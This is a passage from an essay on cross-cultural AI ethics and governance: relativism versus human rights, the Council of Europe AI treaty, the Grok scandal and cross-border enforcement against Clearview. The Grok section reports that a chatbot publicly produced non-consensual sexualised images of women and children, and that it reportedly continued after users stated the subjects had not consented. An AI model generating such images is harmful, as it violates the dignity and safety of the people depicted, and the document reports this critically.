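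Arrow's question assumes that everyone needs the same ranking, and local versions drop that assumption. Within each community, though, majorities can still prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Local versions would help more if members of a community mostly agreed with each other, but most disagreement about values is within countries.

A permanent minority gains if it gets its own version of a model. Māori speakers, who will always be outvoted in New Zealand as a whole, could decide how a Māori-language model treats their stories. But a minority within that community may end up worse off, because it would face the local majority without outside allies. Letting each person choose a version would solve this for a chatbot, but a loan applicant can't choose the bank's software, and a woman can't protect herself from fake nude images by choosing a model that doesn't make them, because other people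 can still use one that does.

### Talking before voting

Deliberation addresses the first of Arrow's conditions, that a method must work for any rankings people might have. Discussion may lead people towards combinations of rankings that never cause cycles.

Suppose the people who can't afford a therapist learn that the safety checks would let company staff read their conversations. They still put access first, but now prefer privacy to safety. The bereaved agree, so privacy now beats safety by a majority, and it still beats access. The groups still have three different rankings, but the cycle is gone because nobody puts privacy last any more, which makes it a compromise between the other two. In 1948, the economist Duncan Black showed that majority preferences never form a cycle if the options can be arranged along one line so that each person likes an option less the further it is from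 their favourite.

Some evidence suggests that discussion has this effect. A 2013 paper by List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean examined deliberative polls, in which a sample of citizens studies an issue, questions experts and talks it over. Afterwards, people's rankings were closer to Black's pattern, especially on less prominent issues. This is encouraging for companion AI, on which few people have had to take a position.

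Companies have made little use of deliberation so far. Anthropic called its 2023 exercise an "online deliberation process", but participants only wrote statements and voted on other people's. Huang and colleagues suggest that letting participants talk to each other could produce "a more reflective public voice". OpenAI's participants judged each response without weighing one principle against another, and the company wants to give people more time and context.

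Discussion has its own risks for a minority. The political scientist Lynn Sanders argued in "Against Deliberation" (1997) that it favours people who are already used to being heard. A Dalit borrower might have to explain caste to a room of confident strangers, and reveal her own to do so. If she persuades them, they will vote willingly to protect her, which is more than any voting formula could give her. Otherwise, she loses the vote just as she would have without the discussion. She would be safer with a right against caste discrimination that she could enforce in court, whatever the consultation concluded.

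## Whether one culture's definition may bind another

A right can protect a Dalit borrower from the majority only if somebody establishes it without waiting for the majority to agree. India's constitution did this by outlawing untouchability in 1950. In a country without such a law, the pressure to protect her might come from abroad, and officials could object that foreigners have no business deciding what fairness means there. Some of them would be defending their own position, but many people without that motive feel the same way. Relativism, the view that moral claims are true or justified only relative to a culture or moral framework, seems to support them.

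### The relativist argument

The argument usually has three steps:

1. Moral codes differ between cultures.
2. No standard outside all cultures ranks these codes.
3. So no society may impose its code on another.

The American Anthropological Association sent the United Nations its *Statement on Human Rights* in 1947, while the UN was drafting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The statement argued that people become who they are through their culture, that nobody had found a scientific way to rank cultures, and that a declaration based on one culture's values would apply less well to everyone else. The anthropologists had good reason to worry, because Europeans and Americans had long called other peoples backward in order to exploit them and deny them self-government.

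Moral codes probably differ less than they seem to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) explains that some apparent moral disagreements are really about facts or circumstances. Two countries with different rules on cameras in factories may both care about workers' safety and disagree only about whether cameras prevent accidents. It is also misleading to treat each culture as having a single code. Most disagreement about values is within countries, so a country's "code" may be only the view that prevailed there.

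Disagreement doesn't prove that there is no right answer, since people once disagreed about whether the sun went round the earth. Relativists reply that astronomers at least agree on what would settle such a question, whereas two societies with different moral outlooks may not. Their opponents blame many moral disagreements on prejudice, self-interest or factual mistakes, and defenders of slavery did often have a financial interest in it. Neither side can prove its case. But even if some moral disagreements have no rational solution, it doesn't follow that every society is right by its own standards. A sceptic could conclude instead that nobody knows what is right. The anthropologists' point about ranking cultures is also weaker than they thought, because we can condemn caste discrimination in lending without ranking Indian culture below any other.

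The third step is the weakest. In the chapter *Interlude* of his 1972 book *Morality*, the philosopher Bernard Williams called this kind of relativism "possibly the most absurd view" in moral philosophy. Its supporters first say that "right" can only mean "right for a given society", and then that it is wrong for any society to interfere with another, which is a rule for all societies. By their own definition, they can say only that non-interference is right for societies whose codes favour it, so an empire whose code favoured conquest would be doing nothing wrong by conquering others.

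Williams did not think societies should interfere with each other freely. He acknowledged that many had done so without understanding what they saw, and often more brutally than the people they were trying to stop. But he denied that a bad record always obliges someone to stand aside. A burglar who finds the owner of the house trying to murder somebody may intervene, even though he is trespassing.

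The anthropologists struggled with the question of governments that oppressed their own people. They hoped that a population's underlying values would restrain these governments, but this could work only where those values existed and people could act on them. In a 1999 declaration, the American Anthropological Association supported people's right to their culture as long as they do not diminish "the same capacities of others".

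### A relativism with limits

The philosopher David Wong's version of relativism avoids most of these problems. In *Moral Relativism and Pluralism*, Wong (2023) argues for a "bounded plurality" of true moralities, meaning that there is more than one, but not everything a society believes qualifies. He thinks morality exists to help people cooperate and individuals flourish. Because people are partly selfish, any adequate morality must include some return of good for good. It must also protect close relationships, such as those in a family, since children need them to become capable adults.

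Many moralities could pass these tests. One society might rank relationships above personal autonomy and another might do the reverse, without either making a mistake. On Wong's view, the loan applicant's brother could be right to expect a say in her borrowing under one adequate morality, and she could be right to refuse him under another. But a morality that let one caste live off another's work and give nothing back would presumably fail the tests.

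Wong also makes a better argument for tolerance in *Moral Relativity* (1984), where he adds the principle that we should not interfere with people unless we could justify the interference to them if they were rational and well informed. Suppose one society values free speech and another restricts the press for the good of the community. If both moralities are adequate, the first society may have no argument that the second has reason to accept, so it should leave the second alone. But the principle also applies within countries, so a government that censors a journalist would have to justify the censorship to her.

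Wong later argued that every adequate morality must include "accommodation", a willingness to live peacefully with people who disagree, learn from them and compromise. Because he bases accommodation on what all societies need, Williams's objection doesn't affect this argument, but it also isn't really an argument from relativism.

It is less clear which group's morality applies to a person. Christopher Gowans, reviewing Wong's *Natural Moralities* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, gave the example of a few Confucian families in a mostly individualistic country. They belong to both groups, whose values conflict, and Wong doesn't fully explain which values make their moral judgements true. The same problem arises for an individualistic daughter in a Confucian society. Gowans also notes that a universalist could accept most of the variety Wong wants by saying that one morality requires different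 things in different circumstances. A regulator would have much the same job under either theory, finding the limits that apply everywhere and leaving room for choice within them.

### Human rights as a common standard

Universalists usually look for those limits in human rights. The UN adopted the Universal Declaration in December 1948 with 48 of its 58 members in favor (Malay Mail, 2023). Nobody voted against it, but eight countries abstained and two were absent. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, South Africa abstained because of the provisions on racial discrimination, and Saudi Arabia because of those on women's rights and changing one's religion. The Soviet Union and its allies wanted more emphasis on economic and social rights.

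In *The Relative Universality of Human Rights (Revised)*, Donnelly (2006) defended the Declaration without claiming that all cultures had always believed in human rights. He thought that no society before the seventeenth century had widely accepted equal rights for every individual, and that medieval Christians would have found the idea abominable. He also doubted that anyone could derive human rights from a moral theory that everybody would accept.

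Donnelly considered human rights universal for more practical reasons. Modern states and markets threaten people's dignity in similar ways everywhere, and nobody has yet found a better protection than human rights. Nearly all governments accept the Declaration, and by May 2006 the six main human rights treaties had an average of 166 parties each, about 85 percent of all states. Followers of many religions and philosophies have also come to endorse these rights. All of this could change, so he called the universality "relative".

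Donnelly's argument from shared threats applies well to AI. A firm can sell the same scoring model to banks in Nigeria and Norway, and a borrower in either country may need to correct a mistake in a database she has never seen. Her culture may have customs about what she owes her brother, but it probably has none for dealing with a scoring firm. The treaty figures are weaker evidence, because governments sign treaties they don't intend to keep. Donnelly also believed that most people choose human rights when they get the chance, but he gave no survey evidence for this.

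In *Neither Relative nor Universal* (2008), the political scientist Michael Goodhart agreed with much of this but thought it confusing to call rights both "universal" and "contingent and relative". In his view, human rights are legitimate because they help people resist domination by officials, landowners, husbands or parents. This account is easier to extend to employers and AI companies than one that focuses on the state. It also implies that an official can't reject a right on his people's behalf just because he has no use for it himself.

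Like Rawls, Donnelly distinguished a concept from its conceptions, but he added a third level, implementation, at which countries have much freedom. If the concept is that people may challenge decisions that seriously affect them, one country might conceive of it as a right to an explanation and another as a right to a hearing. Each could then implement its right through its own offices and deadlines. Donnelly wanted concepts to be the same everywhere and thought it desirable for implementations to vary.

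He would tolerate some departures from international norms. He was more sympathetic if a government accepted most human rights and argued seriously for a limited exception, or if a practice mattered deeply to some group. He was less sympathetic the more coercion the departure involved. He therefore accepted the United States' refusal to ban hate speech that doesn't incite violence, although international treaties call for a ban. He also thought a rule against Muslims leaving Islam was "probably" acceptable if the penalties were mild and never included death. That seems too generous, because Article 18 of the Declaration expressly includes the freedom to change one's religion, and the person who wants to leave doesn't share the tradition.

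### Who was absent in 1948

Many of the people the Declaration covers had no part in writing it. Colonial powers still ruled most of Africa in 1948, and South Africa was one of the continent's four UN members. The legal scholar Makau Mutua, whom Donnelly quotes, sees the human rights movement as a continuation of the "Eurocentric colonial project".

Unequal power did affect the text of the Universal Declaration, whose drafters left out an article on minority rights. *Minorities the missing article in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights* (1999) reports that Britain and France opposed the article, as did countries in the Americas, Australia and New Zealand, which feared it would hinder assimilation. The omission may partly explain why international law gives Indigenous peoples such modest protection. A Māori group that wants control of its recordings would have a stronger case if the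 Declaration had included such an article.

But other states helped the colonial powers write the Declaration. openDemocracy's *How human rights went global* reports that delegates from 56 states considered more than 150 amendments. Egypt's delegate supplied the words that extend the rights to "the peoples of territories under their jurisdiction", which included colonies. Empires had little to gain from promising equal rights to people they ruled without consent.

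The United Nations' *Universal Declaration of Human Rights* page includes the argument that the text became universal mainly because later generations in many cultures recognised their own aspirations in it. This reasonably defends what the drafters included, but it doesn't make up for what they left out. The unfairness of the 1948 process is a good reason to add to the Declaration, but not to deny its protection to a woman in a former colony who wants to use it against her government.

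### The decolonial critique of AI ethics

Decolonial critics think something similar is happening with AI, and that companies as well as governments are now imposing values. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (Gwagwa and Mollema, 2024) describes two injustices. One is "cultural imposition", where poorer countries have to live with rules and products designed in the United States, Europe or China. The other is "hermeneutical injustice", which here means that powerful countries don't treat other people's ways of understanding AI as legitimate knowledge.

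Some companies imagine the ideal AI as a companion that helps each user pursue personal goals. Gwagwa and Mollema object that this assumes a Western idea of a good life. Someone who thinks in terms of Ubuntu might want AI that strengthens a community instead. Africans are free to build such a system, but few can afford to train a competitive model. Following the philosopher Philip Pettit, Gwagwa and Mollema argue that a company can dominate people by restricting their choices, even if those people don't notice.

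Gwagwa and Mollema want a worldwide consensus on AI's main benefits and harms, with shared procedures and essential standards, based on human rights, so they are not relativists. They say that Western values are not wrong in themselves, and object instead to who decides. This objection is strong against the AI principles of the 2010s, because very few of them came from Africa or South America. It is harder to tell how much chatbots are changing anyone's values, because the argument is mostly conceptual and doesn't measure this.

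Other philosophers think decolonial writers give Europe too much credit. In *Against Decolonisation* (2022), the Nigerian philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò argued that people who treat modern ideas such as individual rights as belonging to the West ignore the Africans who adopted and developed them. Younas objects to treating cultures as closed, since values change when people from different traditions meet. Governments can also misuse the critique by calling any criticism of their surveillance colonial, as some misused "Asian values".

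These replies suggest that it is a mistake to judge a rule by where it came from, though they don't excuse leaving Africans out of the drafting. If a data labeller in Kenya wants to join a trade union, whether she can use her right to do so against an American company matters much more to her than the fact that Europeans helped write it.

### Agreeing on rules but not on reasons

According to *The Long and Influential Life of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights*, the French philosopher Jacques Maritain assembled a committee for UNESCO in 1946 to study the theory behind a declaration of rights. He later said that people with fiercely opposed beliefs had agreed about the rights "on condition that no one asks us why". The computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt hopes for similar agreement on AI. He told Shao (2026), in *AI ethics should reflect common values of humanity, says UK AI expert*,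 that some Western ethical principles have parallels in Confucian thought and that societies might agree on shared values without imposing one tradition.

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls described an "overlapping consensus", in which people support the same norms, each for reasons found in their own religion or philosophy. He contrasted this with a truce, which each side keeps only until it is strong enough to win. If two countries ban AI voice-cloning scams because both consider fraud wrong, the ban should survive a change in the balance of power between them, but a country that agreed only to avoid sanctions may drop the ban once the threat of sanctions is gone.

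Rawls had a single democratic society in mind, and for the world as a whole he defended a shorter list of rights than the Declaration's. Charles Taylor was more hopeful, and thought people could agree on norms first and come to understand each other's reasons later. In "Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights" (1999), he discussed Thai Buddhists who supported human rights and democracy without relying on a Western theory of the individual, because they believed in non-violence and in each person's responsibility for their own enlightenment.

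However, people who agree on a rule for different reasons can still disagree about a new case because their reasons differ. For example, they may agree that an AI imitating a dead man's voice must not beg his widow to keep paying, but disagree about whether it should remind her that he is dead.

Incompletely theorised agreements require even less common ground. Cass Sunstein's term covers vague declarations, but also agreements on a particular result or a fairly specific rule, reached without settling the deeper principles. For example, two regulators might ban a toy that secretly records children, one because it invades the child's privacy and the other because it undermines her parents. They wouldn't have to agree on any general principle or give up a deeply held belief. But their agreement gives little guidance about other toys. The second regulator may not object, for instance, to a toy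 that records children with their parents' permission.

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea in "Bridging the Gap" (2021) to the split between people who worry about the harms AI already causes and people who worry about more powerful systems in the future. They urged both camps to work together on policies that each had its own reasons to want. The advice is sensible, but it is only indirect evidence about agreement between cultures, because the two camps belong largely to the same professional world.

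Michael Walzer thought that people everywhere share a small core of morality. In *Thick and Thin* (1994), he recalled seeing marchers in Prague on television in 1989, carrying signs that said "Truth" and "Justice". He knew at once what they meant, although he might have disagreed with them about health care or taxes. The shared core is "thin" and consists mostly of rules against murder, torture, deceit and tyranny. Each society also has its own "thick" morality, full of local history and detail. The thin core is a good basis for condemning a government that uses AI to hunt down dissidents, but it doesn't determine what a bank must explain to a loan applicant.

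In "Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment" (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, argued that AI developers should look for fair principles that people with different beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than try to discover the one true morality and build it into their systems. He considered three ways to find such principles: an overlapping consensus, perhaps based on human rights; social choice methods such as voting; and Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose principles without knowing what position they will have in society.

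In five experiments published in 2023, Laura Weidinger, Gabriel and colleagues tested the veil of ignorance with 2,508 people. Participants chose a principle for an AI assistant helping a group. Those who didn't know their position in the group were more likely to want the assistant to prioritize the worst-off member. This is evidence that the veil can reduce self-interest, but it doesn't remove differences in values, because someone who believes that daughters should obey their parents can still believe it without knowing whether she will be a daughter or a parent.

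Human rights also leave much of an AI model's behaviour unspecified. They include a right to refuse an arranged marriage, but they don't determine what tone a model should take when a user asks whether to accept one. In 2025, Joel Leibo and colleagues, several of them also at DeepMind, argued that AI researchers too often assume that reasonable people would eventually agree on morality. They compared society to a patchwork quilt and wanted AI systems to follow the norms of each setting. That would suit a model that gives advice on table manners, but a model that follows unjust norms, such as those of a village that shuns Dalits, helps to enforce them. Gabriel and Geoff Keeling also accepted in 2025 that principles for AI should vary with context, but wanted those principles to come from a fair process that could justify them to the people affected.

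### The margin of appreciation

For decades, the European Court of Human Rights has held states to shared rights while leaving each state some room in how it applies them. The court calls this room the "margin of appreciation".

The classic case is *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976). Richard Handyside had published an English edition of *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a Danish book for schoolchildren with frank advice about sex. An English court convicted him under the obscenity laws, though the book circulated freely in much of Europe. He argued before the European Court of Human Rights that the conviction violated his freedom of expression, and lost by 13 votes to 1. The judges found no uniform European idea of morals and thought national authorities better placed to decide what protecting morals required. They also insisted that the European court must supervise those decisions, and that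 freedom of expression covers ideas that "offend, shock or disturb".

The margin is narrower than *Handyside* might suggest. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a Romanian company monitored an engineer's messages on an account he had opened for work, including intimate ones to his fiancée and his brother, then dismissed him for personal use of the internet. Few European countries had specific laws on the subject, so the court gave states a wide margin in regulating it. But the judges held, by 11 votes to 6, that Romania had failed to protect the engineer's private life, because its courts had not properly examined whether the company had warned him about the nature and extent of the monitoring, whether it had a good enough reason, or whether it could have used a less intrusive method. The judges added that an employer's rules cannot reduce a worker's private social life to zero.

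If judges widen the margin when European countries have no common approach, workers may get the least protection from new technology such as AI, because few countries have laws on it yet. The legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti argued in 1999 that a wide margin is also unsuitable for disputes about minorities. National politics has often already failed them, so deferring to national authorities means deferring to the majority that outvoted them.

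### A shared minimum for emotion recognition at work

Countries negotiating a common rule on emotion recognition could use the court's approach. The EU has mostly banned software that infers workers' emotions, and other countries may not want to go that far. A shared minimum would contain only what workers could accept whether they care most about respect, welfare or relationships.

| Issue | What the minimum would require | What each country could decide |
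|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Employers tell workers what the software records and infers | Whether workers must also consent, and whether a union can consent for them |
| Punishment | Nobody loses pay or a job because of the software's reading alone | Whether employers may use the readings for other purposes, such as training |
| Safety | Employers use safety data only for safety | Which jobs justify monitoring, for example for tired drivers |
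| Complaints | Somebody independent of the employer hears them | Whether that is a court, a labour inspector or another body |
| Beliefs | No employer uses the software to detect political or religious loyalty | Only how to enforce the ban |

Secret monitoring is unacceptable on all three views because it deceives workers, leaves them unable to correct mistakes that may harm them, and betrays the trust a Confucian would expect between employer and staff. The rule on punishment also has a factual basis. In a 2019 review of research on facial expressions, Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues found that people scowl only about 30 percent of the time when they are angry. An employer who dismisses a worker because software labels her expression hostile may be wrong about her.

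Countries could still differ a great deal under the minimum. The South China Morning Post reported in 2024 that the Japanese supermarket chain Aeon was using software to rate its staff's smiles and greetings. Many Europeans would find this degrading, while a Japanese customer may see a proper greeting as part of good service. Japan could allow the software if the staff knew about it and no one lost pay over a score. The EU could keep its stricter ban at home, but its own distaste would not be enough to justify demanding the same ban in Japan.

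The rule on beliefs would be the hardest to agree on, because the governments most likely to want loyalty tests would refuse to sign it. The Universal Declaration includes freedom of thought, and Donnelly is less tolerant of local exceptions as coercion grows, though a relativist might say that a loyalty test is right for a society that values unity. A worker who has to look enthusiastic at a political meeting to keep her job has not agreed to anything, so her government can't cite her silence as proof that her culture approves.

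## Enforcement across borders

Even if every government accepted that shared minimum, a factory in Malaysia could still secretly monitor its workers with software from a company in California. Malaysian officials could fine the software company, but they couldn't search its California offices or seize its bank account there. Enforcement might fail because Californians see nothing wrong with secret monitoring, because Malaysian law doesn't cover foreign suppliers, or because a court case abroad would cost more than the fine. People who blame failed enforcement on a clash of values often haven't ruled out the other explanations.

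### A treaty that lets states choose

The Council of Europe's convention on AI is the first binding international treaty on the subject. The Council has 46 member states and is separate from the EU. Governments that join the treaty must protect dignity, equality and privacy throughout an AI system's life, and provide remedies for people whose rights the system violates. Members will hold a conference to discuss how well they are carrying out the treaty, but it doesn't create a court.

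According to the Council of Europe, five signatories must ratify its treaty on AI and human rights, including at least three of the Council's member states. The treaty then takes effect on the first day of the month after a further three months. Werner announced in an August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (2024) that the United Kingdom, France, Norway and others had ratified the treaty and that it would apply from 1 November 2025.

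Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, shows that the EU and 20 countries had signed the treaty by late October 2026, but only the EU had ratified it. The United Kingdom and Norway were among the signatories, and France wasn't listed. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it isn't a member state. Four more signatories have to ratify, so the treaty can't take effect before February 2027.

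The treaty fully covers public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. For other private companies, Article 3(1)(b) requires each government to "address risks and impacts", either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". Each government must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies. This was a compromise, since the United States had wanted to leave private companies out unless a government opted to include them.

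Three declarations are on record. Norway will apply the principles and obligations to private companies. The EU will do the same through its AI Act and says other EU laws may also contribute. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" but doesn't specify them.

If all three ratify, a loan applicant in Oslo will be able to compare her bank's conduct with the treaty's principles. An applicant in Dublin will have to look at data protection law and the AI Act's postponed duties for credit scoring. An applicant in Kyiv will have to wait and see what her government considers appropriate, because Ukraine's declaration contains nothing specific she can rely on. Ukraine is at war and may have good reason not to commit itself to details.

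These differences don't show that Norwegians and Ukrainians disagree about how banks should treat people. This treaty forbids almost all reservations, unlike the women's rights treaty, but a government can accept every principle in it and still decide how far companies have to follow them.

### The Grok images

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, built into his social network, X. In late December 2025, X users began asking it to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. Computer Weekly reports that the research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week to 1 January and found that 53 percent contained people in "minimal attire", most of them women.

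The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated that Grok had made three million sexualised images of women and children within days, according to LexisNexis (2026). The group extrapolated from a sample, and it counted pictures of people in swimwear, so many of the images were probably legal in most countries. Others were clearly illegal, and *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

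*Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) records what governments did in the first half of January. Prosecutors in Paris confirmed an investigation on the 2nd, and India's IT ministry sent X a formal notice on the 3rd. On the 8th, the European Commission ordered X to keep all its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. On the 10th, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok, and Malaysia followed a day later. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened a formal investigation on the 12th. On the 14th, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis.

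These authorities were responding to the same images, but they relied on quite different laws and reasons.

| Authority | Ground | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Sexual deepfakes without consent violate human rights, dignity and citizens' security online | Blocked Grok on 10 January; restored access on 1 February, with conditions |
| Malaysia | A 1998 law against sending obscene, indecent or grossly offensive content | Blocked Grok on 11 January; announced legal action on 13 January; restored access on 23 January |
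| India | X's duty of care as a platform, including for "obscene, nude, indecent" content | Told X that its first reply was not good enough |
| Canada | Use of personal data without consent | Extended an existing privacy investigation of X to xAI |
| United Kingdom | X's duties to protect users from illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent | Investigation still open |
| European Union | X's duties to assess and reduce the risks its service creates | Investigation still open |

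Nobody in the table defended the images. This looks like Rawls's overlapping consensus, but the authorities objected for different reasons, and those would matter in another case. If a woman asked Grok for a nude picture of herself and posted it, Canada's privacy commissioner would have little reason to object, but Malaysian officials could still call the picture obscene.

The governments also differed over procedure. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within days and negotiated afterwards. Malaysia's regulator called its block "preventive and proportionate" and said it would last until X had effective safeguards. In Britain, Ofcom has to gather evidence, issue a provisional decision and let X respond before it can fine the company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, and only a court can block the site. This process protects companies from a mistaken or politically motivated regulator,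 but it leaves victims waiting. The blocks were faster, but they may not have caused X to change its policy, because X was also under pressure from London, Brussels and California that week.

### Whether the law covers Grok

Much of the delay since January has been about legal scope. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom concluded on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case, so it could pursue the social network but not the chatbot's developer. *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms*, by the law firm Katten, explains that the UK's Online Safety Act treats an AI image posted on a social network the same as one made by a person. But the Act doesn't cover a chatbot that talks only to its user, doesn't search multiple websites and can't generate pornography. This gap exists because British lawmakers were mainly thinking about social networks and search engines when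 they passed the Act in 2023, not because they decided that a fake nude from a separate app is harmless.

Ofcom narrowed its case further on 14 October. According to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), some users who had not proved their age could still see pornography on X, which X fixed once Ofcom raised it. Ofcom has therefore set aside X's duties to children and will concentrate on illegal content. The problem X fixed was not directly related to Grok. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Grok was still producing sexualised images of people even when the user said those people hadn't consented, though it is unclear who ran the tests behind this claim or when.

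The EU has a similar question of scope. On 26 January 2026, the European Commission said in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* that it would examine whether X had assessed the risks of Grok before adding it to the network, as the Act requires very large platforms to do. Vergnolle found that X had published three annual risk reports, none of which assessed Grok. One report acknowledged that people who spread child abuse images work hard to evade controls, but still rated the risk as low.

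X could argue that Grok is a separate product. Vergnolle says that it is either part of X or a "related system", and that the law covers both. Her reading seems right, because otherwise a platform could exclude most of its features from assessment by giving them different brand names. The Commission had still not ruled by 3 December. Its order to keep documents expires at the end of the month unless the Commission extends the order.

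On 2 December, the day the EU's separate ban on AI nudification tools took effect, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were stopping such apps from spreading (Benton, *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect*, 2026). A day later, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still available in the EU (NewsIreland.EU, *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online*, 2026), though one day is too short to judge a ban. But Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new rule when it hadn't finished enforcing the old one. Her doubt is reasonable for X, which the Digital Services Act already covers, but less so for small websites that only offer nudification, because they aren't very large platforms and have no duty to write risk reports.

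### The free-speech defence

Musk responded to Ofcom's investigation by accusing the British authorities of censorship (Belanger, 2026, *UK probes X over Grok CSAM scandal; Elon Musk cries censorship*). The charge deserves an answer, because some of the measures against Grok did affect lawful speech. Blocking a chatbot stops everyone from using it, including people who want help with homework. Malaysia's law against offensive content also has a bad record. In 2018, a court convicted the artist Fahmi Reza under it for drawing the prime minister as a clown. Anyone who approves of the law because it was used against Grok should also consider that conviction.

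The free-speech defence is much weaker for the images themselves. The United States protects speech more strongly than almost any other country, yet Congress made it a crime in 2025 to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican sponsor of the law, called the Grok images a "clear violation" of it. A regulator who orders a company to stop undressing women in photographs isn't suppressing an opinion. The images can also discourage speech, since a woman who finds a fake nude of herself under each of her posts may well stop posting.

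In early January, X's safety account said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). X didn't claim that illegal images were free speech. Ireland's communications minister said that responsibility lay with users, not X, though his colleagues in government disagreed.

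This disagreement about responsibility resembles the one between the credit-scoring supplier, the bank and the clerk. Users who asked for the images share the blame. But unlike people who upload pictures they already have, these users needed Grok to make the images. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users. A company that assigns so few people to preventing misuse can't reasonably hold its users solely responsible for it.

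U.S. federal regulators had taken no official action by mid-January, although the Justice Department promised to prosecute people who made or possessed AI-generated images of child abuse. Three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to enforce their app store rules, and California's attorney general opened an investigation.

In September, the Justice Department applied to support X's attempt to have an EU court annul a €120 million fine (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The fine concerns X's blue checkmarks, which the Commission considered deceptive, and is unrelated to Grok. American officials have often called the EU's platform rules censorship, but the department's statement on this case was about jurisdiction, accusing the Commission of trying to regulate American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction".

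That description fits X poorly, because X has millions of European users and serves them through a company registered in Dublin. The objection would be more convincing if it were about making the American owners pay. X has also changed what the Commission complained about, and the EU accepted X's proposed remedies in July, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). X can evidently comply with the rule, though it denies that the Commission may fine it for the breach.

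### Clearview's unpaid fines

European regulators have had even less success with Clearview AI, a company based in New York with no European office. Clearview has copied billions of photographs of faces from the internet without asking the people in them. Its customers are mainly police forces, which upload a picture of someone and receive matching pictures with links to their sources. The GDPR covers companies outside the EU if they monitor the behaviour of people inside it, and the UK kept the same rule after leaving. Regulators in five countries decided that Clearview's monitoring was illegal.

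| Country | Year | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 and 2023 | €20 million, then €5.2 million for ignoring the order that came with it |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million, with up to €5.1 million more if the violations continued |

The fines in the four EU countries come to €95.7 million, and none of their regulators is known to have collected any of it. Clearview argued that the GDPR didn't apply to it because it had no office or customers in the EU, and its chief legal officer called the Dutch decision "unenforceable". The Dutch regulator said it would look into holding the company's directors personally responsible. In October 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers. A criminal case could put managers at risk of arrest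 if they travel to Austria, which might deter them more than a fine they can ignore from New York.

Clearview contested the British fine and at first won. In October 2023, a tribunal accepted that its service was connected with monitoring people in Britain, but held that British data protection law didn't extend to the activities of its customers, which were foreign police and security agencies. A higher tribunal reversed this in October 2025. It ruled that a private company doesn't escape the law by selling to foreign governments, and sent the case back for a decision on the rest of Clearview's appeal. More than three years after the fine, the judges had mostly discussed whether the regulator could impose it at all.

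A final ruling in Britain wouldn't make an American court collect a regulator's fine. In 1825, Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that "the Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another", and American courts still generally refuse to enforce foreign fines. The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 makes it easier to enforce one country's judgments in another, but it excludes administrative matters such as a regulator's penalty.

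Americans have enforced privacy rules similar to Europe's against Clearview. Illinois has required companies since 2008 to get people's consent before collecting their faceprints. The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview under that law, and in a 2022 settlement the company agreed to stop selling its database to most private businesses across the United States. In 2025, a federal judge approved another settlement, which gave the people in the database 23 percent of the company, a stake then worth about $52 million. People disagree about whether police should search everyone's holiday photographs to find a suspect, but that disagreement divides Americans as well as Europeans, and it doesn't explain why only the Americans got anything from Clearview. The company settled in Illinois because an American court could take its assets.

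Ofcom has much the same trouble with smaller companies. Its head of online safety told a parliamentary committee in a letter, *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), that the regulator had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth over £7 million in total. Two providers had paid a combined £135,000, less than 2 percent of that total. Most of the others are small services abroad with no British assets, and some have set themselves up where company registers reveal little about their owners. Ofcom can't ask a court to block a site just because it hasn't paid a fine, and Griffiths would like Parliament to change this. Griffiths also expects large firms to be more likely to pay, because they have British assets to lose.

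Some companies refuse on principle to comply with foreign rules. The American message board 4chan sued Ofcom in Washington in 2025, arguing that the British rules violated its right to free speech. Other firms make no such argument and hide their owners, which makes them too expensive to pursue.

### The Brussels effect

The EU's AI Act applies to any provider that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also covers foreign providers and deployers if people use the system's output in the EU. Suppose a bank in Dublin buys credit scores from a firm in Singapore that runs its software on servers in India. The Act applies to the firm because the bank uses the scores in Ireland. Foreign providers of high-risk systems will also have to appoint a representative in the EU, so that regulators have someone there to question.

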